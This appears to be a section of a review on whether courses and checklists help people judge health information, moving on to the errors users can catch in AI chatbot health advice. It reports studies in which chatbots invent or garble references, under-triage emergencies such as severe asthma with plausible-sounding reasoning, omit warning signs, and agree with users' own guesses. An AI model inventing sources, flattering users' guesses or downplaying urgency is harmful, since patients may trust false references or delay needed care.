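Mohamed and colleagues' detailed results are much more mixed than their abstract, where they describe all the programmes that built computer, navigation or evaluation skills as "significantly effective". They found this for all three programmes that taught computer skills along with some searching or evaluation. But of the seven that taught only navigation or evaluation, they classed three as effective, three as partly effective and one as ineffective.

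The outcome table also shows that few of the gains were in judgement. Five of the twelve studies have an entry for evaluation skills, and four of the five show a significant improvement. But two of those four entries measure time. One team recorded how long people spent on objective web pages. Another recorded how long people looked at a page of search results after thinking up keywords, and a longer look could mean they were being careful or just slow. The other two gains came from the HIV course and from a tutorial that taught older adults to use MedlinePlus.

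Many of the remaining gains were in confidence or in how people rated their own skills. After a pharmacy outreach programme, 65% of participants strongly agreed that they were more confident about evaluating online health information. Older people who attended a library workshop found it easier to search. Some of the twelve studies had little to do with training. One team added summaries of medical evidence to Wikipedia articles on schizophrenia, then counted visits and downloads. The summaries may well help readers, but they don't train them to judge health information.

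Confidence is a poor measure of how well people judge health information. A good lesson may make someone more accurate but less confident, because it shows them how hard it is to judge a website. To tell whether training worked, researchers need to ask people to judge information whose quality is already known.

### Thirty-nine parents without DISCERN and 27 with it

In *Evaluation of a Web Portal for Improving Public Access...*, Austvoll-Dahlgren, Bjørndal and colleagues (2012) tested a website they had built, Sunn Skepsis ("healthy scepticism"), in Norway. The site had an introduction to research methods, links to research databases, a list of questions to ask a doctor, and the full DISCERN questionnaire. They recruited 96 parents of children under four, who tend to see doctors often and look up health information. They gave 47 parents access immediately and the other 49 access after the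 trial.

The parents with access to the site had three days to explore it, and then all the parents received three tasks, each a week apart. In the judging task, they read a typical web article on how to prevent swine flu, which covered both vaccination and alternative therapies. The researchers told the parents with access to apply all of DISCERN. Both groups then rated the article's overall quality from 1 to 5. Two experts who didn't know which parents were in which group had given it a 1.

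Parents who had DISCERN rated the article 2.41 on average, and those who didn't rated it 2.44. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.90).

The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The researchers wanted 140 parents, but only 27 with access to the website and 39 without it completed this task. More parents dropped out of the group with access, possibly because they had joined to see the website and could already do so. The published averages and spreads give a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.48 to 0.42 for the difference between the groups. Even at the most favourable end of that interval, DISCERN would have closed only about a third of the gap between the parents and the experts.

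A single bad article is also an odd test, because a parent who gave everything a 1 would have agreed perfectly with the experts, so the test can't distinguish good judgment from blanket distrust. This makes the result more discouraging, because blanket distrust would have counted as success and DISCERN didn't produce even that.

The search task went no better. Parents chose their own health question and looked for an answer online, and only three of them used a source that the researchers classed as based on research: two with access to the website and one without. Most of the parents with access went to other sites. (The researchers found this hard to score, because even government pages often didn't say what their advice was based on.)

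The website did seem to make parents more favourable towards searching for health information, by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale (p = 0.03). The researchers compared the groups on many measures, so this could be luck. If the effect was real, parents became keener to search without getting better at judging what they found, which wouldn't obviously make them safer.

### Sixteen hours in Atlanta

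The course for people with HIV involved far more teaching. In *Internet-based health information consumer skills intervention for people living with HIV/AIDS* (2006), the psychologist Seth Kalichman and colleagues reported randomly assigning 448 people in Atlanta to either the course or a support group that met for the same number of hours. They followed both groups for nine months. Because the groups had equal time and company, attention alone is unlikely to explain the differences between their results.

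Most participants were African American, had incomes below $10,000 a year and had hardly used the internet, according to *Study empowers HIV patients to use Internet* (2006), a newsletter article based on an interview with Kalichman. The course had eight two-hour sessions over four weeks, and the first three covered the mouse, the keyboard, search engines and email. To get people interested, the teachers let them look up whatever they liked. The teachers then moved on to HIV and to sorting good information from bad. They later applied the same critical thinking to strangers whom participants might meet online.

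For judging a page, participants learned the PILOT criteria:

- purpose
- information
- links
- originator
- timeliness

These are close to the JAMA benchmarks and are mostly signs of quality. But participants practised using them in a group, on real pages, with a teacher present.

The researchers tested judgement by showing participants two web pages and measuring how well they told the better from the worse. According to Mohamed and colleagues, the people who took the course had improved significantly at this three months later. The review lists gains in internet use and in confidence with health information at three, six and nine months, but a gain in telling the pages apart only at three, so the skill that matters most for a checklist may have faded first.

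Kalichman's team concluded that teaching can make people less vulnerable to misinformation and fraud, which is a broader claim than a test on two web pages can support. Kalichman also said in the interview that people who took the course had become more critical of what they found online. That helps only if they were more critical of bad information than of good. Choosing between two pages does test this, because someone who distrusts both equally gets no credit.

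Participants learned to use the internet and to judge what they found there in the same four weeks, so nobody can say how much the PILOT criteria contributed. It also isn't clear how far the results apply to people today. Lee and colleagues point out that the researchers excluded people who read poorly or already used the internet a lot. A regular ChatGPT user in 2026 would have been excluded for using the internet too much.

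### Shorter lessons in Germany and Japan

A much shorter lesson also had some success. In *When adults without university education search the Internet for health information*, Kammerer, Amann and Gerjets (2015) asked 48 adults to research two unfamiliar health questions online. Between the two searches, some of them had a lesson in evaluating sources. It taught them to compare information across sites and to apply the SEEK criteria, which cover the source, the evidence, the explanation and how the claim fits with what the reader already knows.

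In the second search, people who had taken the lesson spent more time than the control group on objective pages and less on subjective and commercial ones. They were also more likely to reach a decision that agreed with the objective pages, and were more certain of their decision. A week later, participants believed more strongly than before that they should check what they read against other sources.

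This trial comes closest to measuring what a checklist is for, because the researchers looked at what people decided as well as which pages they spent time on. Greater certainty is also less worrying when decisions have improved. But the sample was small, at 48 people. A week later, the researchers measured what people believed about checking, and the surveys of chatbot users suggest that people can believe in checking without doing it.

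Mitsuhashi (2018) tested a course that people in Japan took alone at home, reported in *Effects of two-week e-learning on eHealth literacy*. He randomly assigned 301 adults to take the course or receive no teaching. The course took about ten minutes a day for two weeks and had three units, covering the reliability of online information, research methods, and health claims in social media. In the test, participants looked at five search results and chose which site to open first. The right answer was a government laboratory's site. Two of the other sites belonged to companies and two to people without expertise.

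The share of people choosing the government site rose from 33% to 52% in the group assigned to the course, and stayed at about 31% in the control group. That is a clear gain from a little over two hours of reading, especially since 18% of the people assigned to the course never opened it. But the test was a single question that nobody had validated. People could answer it correctly by remembering that government sites are reliable and recognising the address ending, yet almost half of those offered the course still got it wrong.

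Mitsuhashi also had participants rate their own skill with online health information on a standard questionnaire, scored from 8 to 40. The course group gained 1.57 points more than the control group, a statistically significant difference. However, it had started lower, at 24.5 compared with 25.9, and the two groups finished almost level, at 26.8 and 26.6. Some of the gain may therefore be a low starting score returning towards the average. The choice of website is better evidence, because the groups started level on that measure and finished far apart.

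In the successful tests, in Atlanta, Germany and Japan, participants had to choose the better pages from several, while the Norwegian parents had to judge the quality of one article. Telling that a government site is more reliable than a shop's is easier than noticing what is wrong with a single article. American eighth graders showed the same pattern after a school course on evaluating websites. They became more likely to prefer the more credible of two sources, but few got better at recognising a single deceptive site.

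Like the Norwegian parents, a chatbot user usually has one answer and nothing to compare it with. A lesson that works when people compare two pages will help only if the user finds a second source.

### Teaching people to question the claim

Criteria like PILOT are mostly for judging the page, while another kind of teaching helps pupils judge the claim itself. For example, pupils learn that when a neighbour says a herb cured her headache, they can ask whether the headache would have gone away anyway, and whether anyone has compared people who took the herb with similar people who didn't. These questions work just as well for an advertisement, a relative's advice or a chatbot's answer.

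*Educational interventions to improve people's understanding of key concepts...* (Cusack, Del Mar and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 24 studies of this kind of teaching, 14 of them randomised trials. The subjects included placebos, cause and effect, fair comparisons and how to read medical statistics. The results were mostly favourable. In the randomised trials, people who were taught did significantly better than control groups on 16 of 24 measures of knowledge. Six of the eight trials that measured knowledge and skills together also found significant gains, and the Norwegian DISCERN trial was one of the two that did not.

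Cusack and colleagues were nevertheless cautious. Every randomised trial had a high risk of bias in at least one respect, often because researchers excluded dropouts from their analysis. Researchers took 57 of the 64 measurements immediately or shortly after the teaching, so most of the evidence is about what people remember just after being taught. Only two of the randomised trials measured behaviour.

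One of the more practical successes was a booklet on understanding disease risk and the benefits and harms of treatment, although it was 80 pages long. Its developers tested it in two trials, one with people of high socioeconomic status and one with people of low status. On a test of interpreting medical statistics, readers scored six points higher than the control group in the high-status trial and seven points higher in the low-status trial. This supports Hertwig's view that people can learn to handle absolute numbers without a university education.

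### The Ugandan lessons and podcasts

The largest study in the review was a trial by Informed Health Choices, a project that teaches people in East Africa to assess claims about treatments. It involved 12,639 primary school pupils in Uganda. Teachers taught fifth-year classes for 80 minutes a week over nine weeks, using a comic-style textbook, exercise books, a poster and a teacher's guide. A companion trial tested a podcast series for parents.

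Allen Nsangi, Daniel Semakula and their colleagues published the results of both trials in The Lancet in 2017. To pass, a pupil had to answer at least 13 of 24 multiple-choice questions correctly. At the end of term, 69% of the pupils who had taken the lessons passed, compared with 27% of those who hadn't. The parents took a different test, which 71% of podcast listeners passed, compared with 38% of the control group. No other trial of health-related teaching described here had such a large effect on so many people.

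The project tested people again a year later. Of the pupils who had taken the lessons, 80% passed, compared with 52% of the others. The taught pupils did no worse than before, but the gap shrank from 42 percentage points to 28 because the untaught pupils had improved so much, perhaps from growing older and having seen the test before. The parents who had listened to the podcast lost most of their advantage. Only about 47% of them still passed, compared with about 40% of the control group.

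One possible reason for the difference is that the children had exercises, a teacher who could correct them and classmates to argue with, while the parents mostly just listened. Another is that adults may have firmer views about medicine. The trials weren't designed to separate these explanations, but the comparison suggests that adults may not remember a short guide.

The team later adapted the lessons for secondary schools and ran randomised trials in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda, with 244 schools and more than 11,000 students. This version had ten 40-minute lessons, a little over half the teaching time of the primary course. Combining the three trials, the researchers estimated that the lessons added about 33 percentage points to the share of students who passed. Success in three countries makes it unlikely that the first result depended on a particular set of schools or teachers.

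How well the results reflect people's ability to judge real advice depends on the test, which the project developed and which covers the same concepts as the lessons. Astrid Austvoll-Dahlgren, who led the Norwegian DISCERN trial, also led the test's development. Testing what was taught is reasonable, and the developers validated the questions, which few other researchers in the field had done. But pupils who took the lessons had already met the test's ideas and vocabulary, which is bound to explain some of the gap between them and the other pupils. Iain Chalmers, who co-wrote the review by Cusack and colleagues, also worked on the Ugandan trials, so the review's description of them as promising isn't entirely independent.

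Multiple-choice questions also make it clear to pupils that there is something to judge. A mother reading a chatbot's answer about her son's fever has to notice by herself that the answer contains a claim about a treatment, and then remember to ask what the treatment was compared with.

### Leaving the page

Lateral reading means judging a source by leaving it and seeing what others say about it. The idea comes from watching professional fact-checkers. Stanford education researchers Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew compared ten of them with ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates. In one task, participants looked at pages on bullying from two American organisations of children's doctors. One was the main professional academy, with tens of thousands of members, and the other was a small group that had split from it over adoption by same-sex couples. The fact-checkers opened new tabs to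 look up both organisations, and all of them quickly judged the main academy more reliable. Most of the students stayed on the pages and preferred the splinter group, whose article looked scholarly and had references.

A reader who applied the JAMA benchmarks to the splinter group's page could easily have made the students' mistake. Lateral reading avoids that mistake because a page's owner controls its content but not what other people write about it.

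People can learn the technique in a few hours. Wineburg and his colleagues trained teachers in one American school district to teach it in six 50-minute lessons. The 271 high school students who took the lessons improved significantly more at judging online content than 228 similar students in ordinary classes. The researchers matched the classes instead of assigning them at random, so differences between the schools could explain part of the result.

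Adults who learned online gained less. In a randomised study of 2,666 adults in Germany, one group learned to use lateral reading to tell trustworthy news outlets from untrustworthy ones, and another learned to search for evidence about a particular claim. Both groups got slightly better at telling true from false, although some of the gains were too small to distinguish from zero. Two weeks later all groups had improved, including the control group, and no clear difference remained. The lessons didn't make people worse at recognising accurate news, a reasonable worry about any training in scepticism.

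These studies were about news and general websites. Judging sources in general has been studied far more than health training for the public. *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 64 controlled experiments on four ways to teach this skill, including lateral reading.

Lateral reading needs some adapting for chatbots, because looking up OpenAI doesn't show whether ChatGPT is right about a rash. A user can look up the claim instead, which the second German group learned to do and which Mayo Clinic means by cross-checking. If the chatbot gives a source, the user can also look up its publisher.

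### What separates the trials

The trials differ in so many ways that nobody can say which difference mattered. Cusack and colleagues found very few studies that compared one kind of teaching with another, and no reliable evidence that any kind worked better than the others. Comparisons across the trials still suggest some patterns.

| Teaching | Time | Test of judgement | Result | Latest result for judgement |
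|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISCERN website, Norway | Three days to explore, then three weekly tasks | Rate one poor article | No difference | During the three-week trial |
| PILOT course, Atlanta | 16 hours, including basic computer skills | Tell two web pages apart | Better than a support group | Three months |
| SEEK lesson, Germany | One short lesson | Search for an answer and decide | More decisions in line with objective pages | Second search, after the lesson |
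| E-learning, Japan | A little over two hours | Choose one of five search results | 52% right, compared with 31% | Within about a week |
| Primary school lessons, Uganda | 12 hours | 24 multiple-choice questions | 69% passed, compared with 27% | One year (80% and 52%) |
| Podcasts for parents, Uganda | Several weeks of episodes | Multiple-choice questions | 71% passed, compared with 38% | One year (about 47% and 40%) |
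| Lateral reading, US high schools | Five hours | Judge online content | More improvement than in ordinary classes | End of the course |

Short lessons can improve how people judge health information, at least for a few days. The only large gain known to have lasted a year came from 12 hours of teaching with a teacher present, and by then the taught pupils' lead over untaught pupils had shrunk by a third. The longest course, in Atlanta, spent more than a third of its time on basic computer skills, so a course's total hours are a poor measure of how much training it gave in judging health information.

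The type of test probably affects the results as much as the type of teaching, and success is most likely when the test resembles the lesson. The Japanese course covered the reliability of online information, and participants were tested on spotting a reliable site. The Ugandan lessons explained a set of concepts, and the test questions were about those concepts. The Norwegian parents had to use 16 general questions to judge a particular article about swine flu, which is much closer to how people would use a checklist in daily life.

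Very few of the studies tested whether people could apply a skill in a new setting. Ninth graders who learned to evaluate websites in a history course became better at it than a control group, but didn't transfer the skill to another subject. At a university in Oman, medical and science students often knew valid criteria for judging medical websites but applied them wrongly, and they still applied them wrongly and inconsistently after a lesson on the criteria. Since medical students struggled with this, a worried parent using a leaflet is unlikely to find it easy.

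### Whether a page can do the work of a course

People can learn to judge health information, and checklist writers sometimes cite successful courses as evidence of this. But a checklist includes only the part of a course that fits on a page, and leaves out the hours of practice and correction. Without a trial that compares a course with its own handout, we can't tell how much of the benefit the handout alone would provide.

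The Norwegian trial comes closest to such evidence, but its participants had more help than most checklist readers get. They had a website about why critical assessment matters, explicit instructions to use the questionnaire, and no symptoms to worry about. A newspaper's list of dos and don'ts offers less support, although it is also much shorter and easier to follow than DISCERN.

A one-page checklist may be enough if it gives rules rather than teaching skills. The Japanese trial suggests that many adults can learn a rule like "Open the government site first" from a couple of hours of reading, and perhaps from less. "Ring this number before you change a dose" doesn't require users to judge the AI's answer. But "Ask whether the comparison was fair" means little to someone who hasn't been taught what makes a comparison fair. Checklists could reasonably include more rules like the first two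 and fewer instructions to "evaluate the evidence".

Unlike a lesson, a checklist can be in front of people when they need it. The Ugandan parents forgot much of what they had heard within a year, and a card on the fridge might have reminded them. Pilots use checklists as reminders, but they also have hundreds of hours of training that a checklist could not replace. A health checklist might similarly work best for people who have already taken a course, but they are currently a tiny share of those who ask chatbots about their health.

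Researchers could settle much of this with a trial that compares four groups: people given a one-page checklist, people given a course, people given the course and then the checklist, and people given neither. All participants would judge the same mix of sound and unsound advice, one item at a time, immediately afterwards and again a year later.

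## Which errors in AI health advice a user can catch

Lessons on judging claims apply to chatbots better than lessons on judging web pages do, but a chatbot can make some of the most dangerous errors in health advice without making a false claim. It may leave out a warning, treat an emergency as less urgent than it is, or give a sound answer to a question that leaves out the user's most important symptom.

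### What is left of the old quality signs

Most of the old quality signs don't help users tell a chatbot's good answers from its bad ones because they are the same for every answer. For example, the same company is behind all of ChatGPT's answers.

| Quality sign | On a health website | In a chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Author and credentials | A person or organisation that readers can look up | No author |
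| Owner and funding | Can reveal a commercial interest | The same company for every answer |
| Date | When someone last updated the page | The date of the chat, however old the information is |
| Seal | Someone reviewed the site | Nobody reviews the answer before the user reads it |
| Type of domain | Separates government sites from shops | Applies only to pages that the answer links to |
| References | The writer chose them, and they stay the same | Vary from reply to reply, and may be faulty or invented |
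| Disclaimer | The owner's choice | Depends largely on the model |
| Clear, professional writing | May suggest that someone took care | Present in nearly every answer |

Whether an answer includes a disclaimer depends mainly on the chatbot, so a disclaimer is a poor sign of a careful answer. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) tested what models recommend for mental health problems, using 855 responses from each model. The share of responses with a notice that the chatbot wasn't a doctor ranged from 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 47% for Grok 4.3. Advice to consult a professional appeared in 64% to 98% of responses, depending on the model, so it is too common to help users identify the good ones.

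Answers that are easy to read can mislead users. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions like those patients ask. The physicians saw clear differences in quality between the chatbots, but the laypeople gave all three similar, favourable ratings. The laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians rated them as more accurate and complete. With Gemini, however, they put more trust in the answers that the physicians thought accurate. A sample of ten laypeople with an average age of about 25 can't settle the matter, but the results give little reason to think that patients can tell which answer is better.

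DISCERN's questions about treatment suit chatbot answers better than the JAMA benchmarks do. Anyone can see whether an answer mentions risks, other options and what would happen without treatment, and can ask for whatever is missing. The chatbot will then add it, which makes the answer more complete but gives the user more text to verify.

### Following a chatbot's references

References still differ from one answer to the next, so they could in principle help users separate good answers from bad. Invented references have become rarer. In an earlier test by Walters and others, cited in *Can Artificial Intelligence Support Patient Education in Scabies?*, GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports that ChatGPT-5 invented 7% of 2,736 references on 70 recommendations in orthopaedics. The tasks were different, so this is only a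 rough measure of progress.

Smaller mistakes were much more common than invented references. Only 49% of ChatGPT-5's references had every detail right. Of all its references, 31% had the wrong title and 37% had the wrong PubMed number, which identifies the article in that database. A patient who types in a wrong number will find a different article or none, and may conclude that the chatbot invented the reference. But only 195 of the 1,386 references with a mistake were invented, so a reader who took any mistake as proof of invention would be wrong about six times out of seven.

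The error rate also depends on the product. *Comparative Evaluation of AI Chatbots for Medical Research* tested several chatbots by requesting 90 references from each. ChatGPT gave 46 that exactly matched a real article, and Grok gave 71.

Patients are more likely to get web links than journal references. *Readability and Citation Sources of ChatGPT-Generated Responses to Lymphoma-Related Health Questions* (Basch, González and colleagues, 2026) reports on GPT-5.2's answers to 100 questions about lymphoma, a group of blood cancers. The researchers asked the questions in February and requested sources with links. Of the 548 links, 156 (28.5%) were wrong or didn't open, and four answers had no valid links. Of the 392 valid links, 210 went to government pages. The researchers didn't grade the medical content, so the study can't show whether answers with invalid links were less accurate.

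Many patients find it hard to read the linked page and check whether it supports the answer. GPT-5.2's answers themselves required a college reading level on average, far above the sixth-grade level the American Medical Association recommends for patients.

The page a chatbot links to may not be where its answer came from. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* describes a version of Google's Gemini that gave no sources but had a double-check feature. The feature highlighted passages in green when Google Search found similar content, and linked to a page that wasn't necessarily the original source. Such a link can still help, because a patient needs to know whether a reliable page agrees with the answer, not which page the model drew on. References are therefore more useful for finding a trusted page than as a sign of quality, and someone who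 already trusts a health service's website can go straight there.

### What people did with the chatbots' suggestions

The best evidence on whether users can tell good suggestions from bad is the Oxford experiment that Flashman cites. Bean, Payne and colleagues published it in Nature Medicine in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain), and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

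The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each person worked through one or two scenarios, deciding what level of care to seek and naming the medical conditions that led to that decision, until each group had given 600 responses.

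When given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did no better or worse at choosing the level of care, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the model users.

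Some of the loss occurred during the conversation. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the chats, depending on the model, compared with at least 91% when each model was given the full scenario. The rest occurred afterwards, when people wrote down their answers. After about half of the chats that mentioned a relevant condition, the person's final answer didn't name one.

Participants barely filtered out bad suggestions, so filtering is unlikely to explain why they lost good ones. On average, the chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per chat, of which 34.0% were correct, and participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Someone who picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random would have scored about 34%, so the participants' judgement added less than five percentage points. This improvement was very small but probably real, since the 95% confidence intervals (32.3–35.9%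 and 36.3–41.4%) don't overlap.

A condition missing from the doctors' list is not always a chatbot error, because a careful adviser mentions several possibilities and most of them turn out to be wrong. Some participants may also have added their own ideas. The participants had no checklist, so 38.7% is a baseline and does not show how well people could do with one.

They also didn't seem to notice what they had missed. People who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends or family for medical purposes, even though they had done worse at naming conditions. Still, people across the experiment were more confident in their dispositions when they were right. One participant withheld a piece of information and later used it to test the chatbot's suggestions. Another noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms of a kidney stone and steered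 the conversation to the right answer. But one participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

### Facts that the user never typed

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of these, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to the chatbot's questions. One person with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

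Very small changes in a user's wording can make a big difference to a chatbot's advice, Bean told The New York Times. The newspaper's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes two people given the brain-bleed scenario who sent GPT-4o very similar messages. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one wrote that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to go to the emergency room. It told the other that they might have a migraine or tension headache and should rest in a dark, quiet room.

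Suppose the second person had followed the usual advice and looked up the answer on a health service's website. A page on migraine would probably have recommended a dark, quiet room too. The check would have confirmed the advice, because the advice was reasonable for a migraine. Looking up "severe headache and stiff neck" would have been much more likely to expose the danger. Checks that start again from the symptoms can therefore catch errors that checks on the answer miss, although most guides only recommend checking the answer. (A model that knows about the stiff neck should arguably ask about the onset anyway, so the fault wasn't all the user's.)

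Participants in *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026) knew that wording mattered and thought carefully about each word to avoid leaving anything out. Four of the 15 drew on what had happened at past clinic visits, and three checked or borrowed terms from trusted sources before typing. But this care can't help users include details they don't know are important, such as how quickly a headache came on.

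### Newer chatbots and better questions

Bean and colleagues at Oxford collected their data between August and October 2024, and the three models they tested are now old. Newer models do better on written cases, but the team was unsure whether such gains would carry over to real users.

The largest user study since then tested chatbots that interview users to get the missing facts. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google experiment that ran in the Fitbit app from June 2025 to April 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 13,917 people with real symptoms to five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. One version let the user lead, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Among people who later reported a clinician's diagnosis, the interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average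 at including that diagnosis in their top five.

This is good evidence that a developer can fix much of the problem of incomplete questions without teaching users anything. Breda and colleagues didn't test whether people could tell which of the five diagnoses was right or made better decisions about what level of care to seek, so their study doesn't contradict the Oxford result on filtering. Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China has completed a trial more like Oxford's. *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration* compares people using a chatbot with people using a search engine.

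A chatbot that asks good questions may also make people check less. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), Zheng, Zheng and colleagues had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or a flat. Half of them first answered two clarifying questions. Those who did were more satisfied with the answers, spent less time reviewing them and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones that broke a requirement in the instructions. They were especially likely to miss errors on the subjects the questions had covered. None of the tasks was medical, but a patient who has answered ten sensible questions about a cough could easily feel that the chatbot has understood the problem.

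Better questions could still be worthwhile even if users catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. Suppose an interview cuts wrong answers from 20 in 100 to 12, and the share of errors users catch falls from 30% to 20%. The number of errors that get past users would fall from 14 in 100 answers to just under 10.

In Zheng and colleagues' pilot study, six of 21 people spotted a recommendation that broke one of the stated requirements, but only one spotted a factual error, even though a source that contradicted it was available. People may be better at noticing that advice doesn't fit their needs than at noticing that it is untrue. For health advice, this would favour asking users to check that the chatbot has the correct age, medicines and symptoms for them before they try to check its medical claims.

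### Four kinds of error

What a check can reveal depends on the kind of error.

| Error | Example | What looking up the answer reveals | A more promising check |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | A reference to an article that doesn't exist | Often the error itself | Search for the claim or the title |
| Omission | No warning about a dangerous drug interaction | The missing warning, if the other source has it and the user notices | Read the full leaflet, or ask a pharmacist |
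| Under-triage | "See a doctor tomorrow" for an emergency | Sometimes nothing, because the facts about the condition are right | Compare the symptoms with an official list of emergency signs, or ring a nurse line |
| Answer to an incomplete question | Migraine advice for someone who didn't mention that the headache was sudden | Usually nothing, because the advice fits what the user typed | Start again from the symptoms, or talk to someone who will ask questions |

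These kinds of error overlap. The migraine advice answered an incomplete question and was also a case of under-triage. But a checklist that covers only false statements and fake references leaves out much of what is in the table.

Omissions are still common enough to matter in recent models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on patients' questions about breathing problems. In 50 responses each to high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 recognised all the warning signs 44 times, Gemini 3.5 Flash 39 times and Grok 4.1 34 times. Omissions like these are hard for a user to catch because nothing in the answer shows what is missing, and the rest of it may be entirely accurate.

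Users without medical knowledge can check a chatbot's advice by asking the same question again. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* reports that when researchers entered each case several times, GPT-5's advice on where to seek care was sometimes right and sometimes wrong in 42% of cases. A user who got two different answers would know that one was wrong, but not which one. The check would also miss any mistake that the chatbot repeated.

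### Tests of ChatGPT Health's triage

Under-triage has attracted the most attention because of a test of ChatGPT Health soon after its launch. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 case descriptions and varied details such as the patient's race and sex, producing 960 responses. ChatGPT Health had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department. It chose the 24-to-48-hour option in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%).

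That figure comes from only two conditions. A severe asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 misses, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, accounted for the other five. In 128 responses to four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, ChatGPT Health never recommended too little care. It recommended too much care in 65% of responses to minor problems, but never sent any of those patients to the emergency department.

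The explanations are more worrying, because they can make such errors hard to catch even by careful reading. ChatGPT Health identified the asthma patient's carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor breathing, then played it down because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". A layperson would see a warning sign, some reasoning and a plausible conclusion. Both observations were true, but ChatGPT Health gave too much weight to the patient's speech and too little to the carbon dioxide level, and it takes clinical experience to recognise that.

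Users could not spot some failures from a single answer. When the description of a borderline case included family or friends playing down the symptoms, the share of recommendations that shifted rose from 3% to 13%, and the shifts were slightly more often towards less urgent care. A user who typed "my husband says it's nothing" could not tell whether the remark had changed the advice. People in crisis also can't be expected to notice that a crisis-line banner is missing. In one case, a man described thoughts of taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when he gave only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 when he added normal test results.

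*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) disputes the headline figure. The researchers ran the same 60 cases through six other recent models and varied how the models had to answer. On the four emergency descriptions, under-triage was 17% with the original format, 50% when patients asked in everyday language and the models replied in prose, and 21% when the models had to answer those same messages with a single letter. In every prose reply that missed an emergency, the models advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, usually on the same day. A physician who reviewed a sample also doubted that the asthma patient needed the emergency department. The researchers didn't test ChatGPT Health, so they can't show that its failures came from the format.

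Their findings on prose replies are more useful for checklist writers. In 60% of these replies, the urgency depended on something the patient had to check or report. For suspected ketoacidosis, the typical advice was to test glucose and ketones now, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the results were high or the patient couldn't test. This is sensible for someone who reads all of it and does the test, but someone who remembers only "get seen today" treats the problem as less urgent than the advice did, and checking the answer's accuracy wouldn't reveal that mistake. For such replies, a checklist could have users find every "if" and act on it.

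Under-triage doesn't always lead to harm. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review of purpose-built triage tools, found under-triage rates between 2% and 17%, and none of the studies reported a serious adverse event caused by the AI.

### When the chatbot agrees with the user

People often have a guess about their symptoms before they ask a chatbot, and a wrong answer that matches the guess is especially hard to catch. Several participants in the Oxford experiment asked about their own theories, with questions like "Could this be related to stress?"

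*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), published in November, describes an online experiment on how people react when an AI agrees with them. Each of the 81 participants read eight short cases. For each case, they chose one of three diagnoses, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, heard what they believed was an AI's recommendation, and then chose again. The researchers had scripted the recommendations to agree with the participant's first choice in half the cases and contradict it in the rest.

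Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. People have no reason to change an answer that the AI has just confirmed, so this gap alone isn't evidence of bias. The confidence ratings are stronger evidence, because agreement raised average confidence from 4.46 to 5.42, while contradiction lowered it only from 4.42 to 4.34. Participants also made their final choice in an average of 2.7 seconds after agreement and 6.0 seconds after contradiction.

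The AI in this experiment agreed with whatever the participant had picked, so its agreement didn't justify extra confidence in the diagnosis, as it might have if the AI were usually right. A chatbot that tends to side with its users would give them the same false comfort. The experiment can't show how often people ended up with a wrong diagnosis, because the researchers didn't score any option as correct. The participants were also mostly under 35, came largely from the researchers' own networks and weren't ill.

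People who check an answer only when it seems strange are likely to miss mistakes that match what they already believe. They can also be misled when they are right and the chatbot is wrong, since users changed their minds nearly half the time when the chatbot contradicted them. One remedy is to describe the symptoms without including a guess about the cause, so that the chatbot has no guess to confirm. Another is to ask what else could explain the symptoms.

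### A checklist applied to the bromide case

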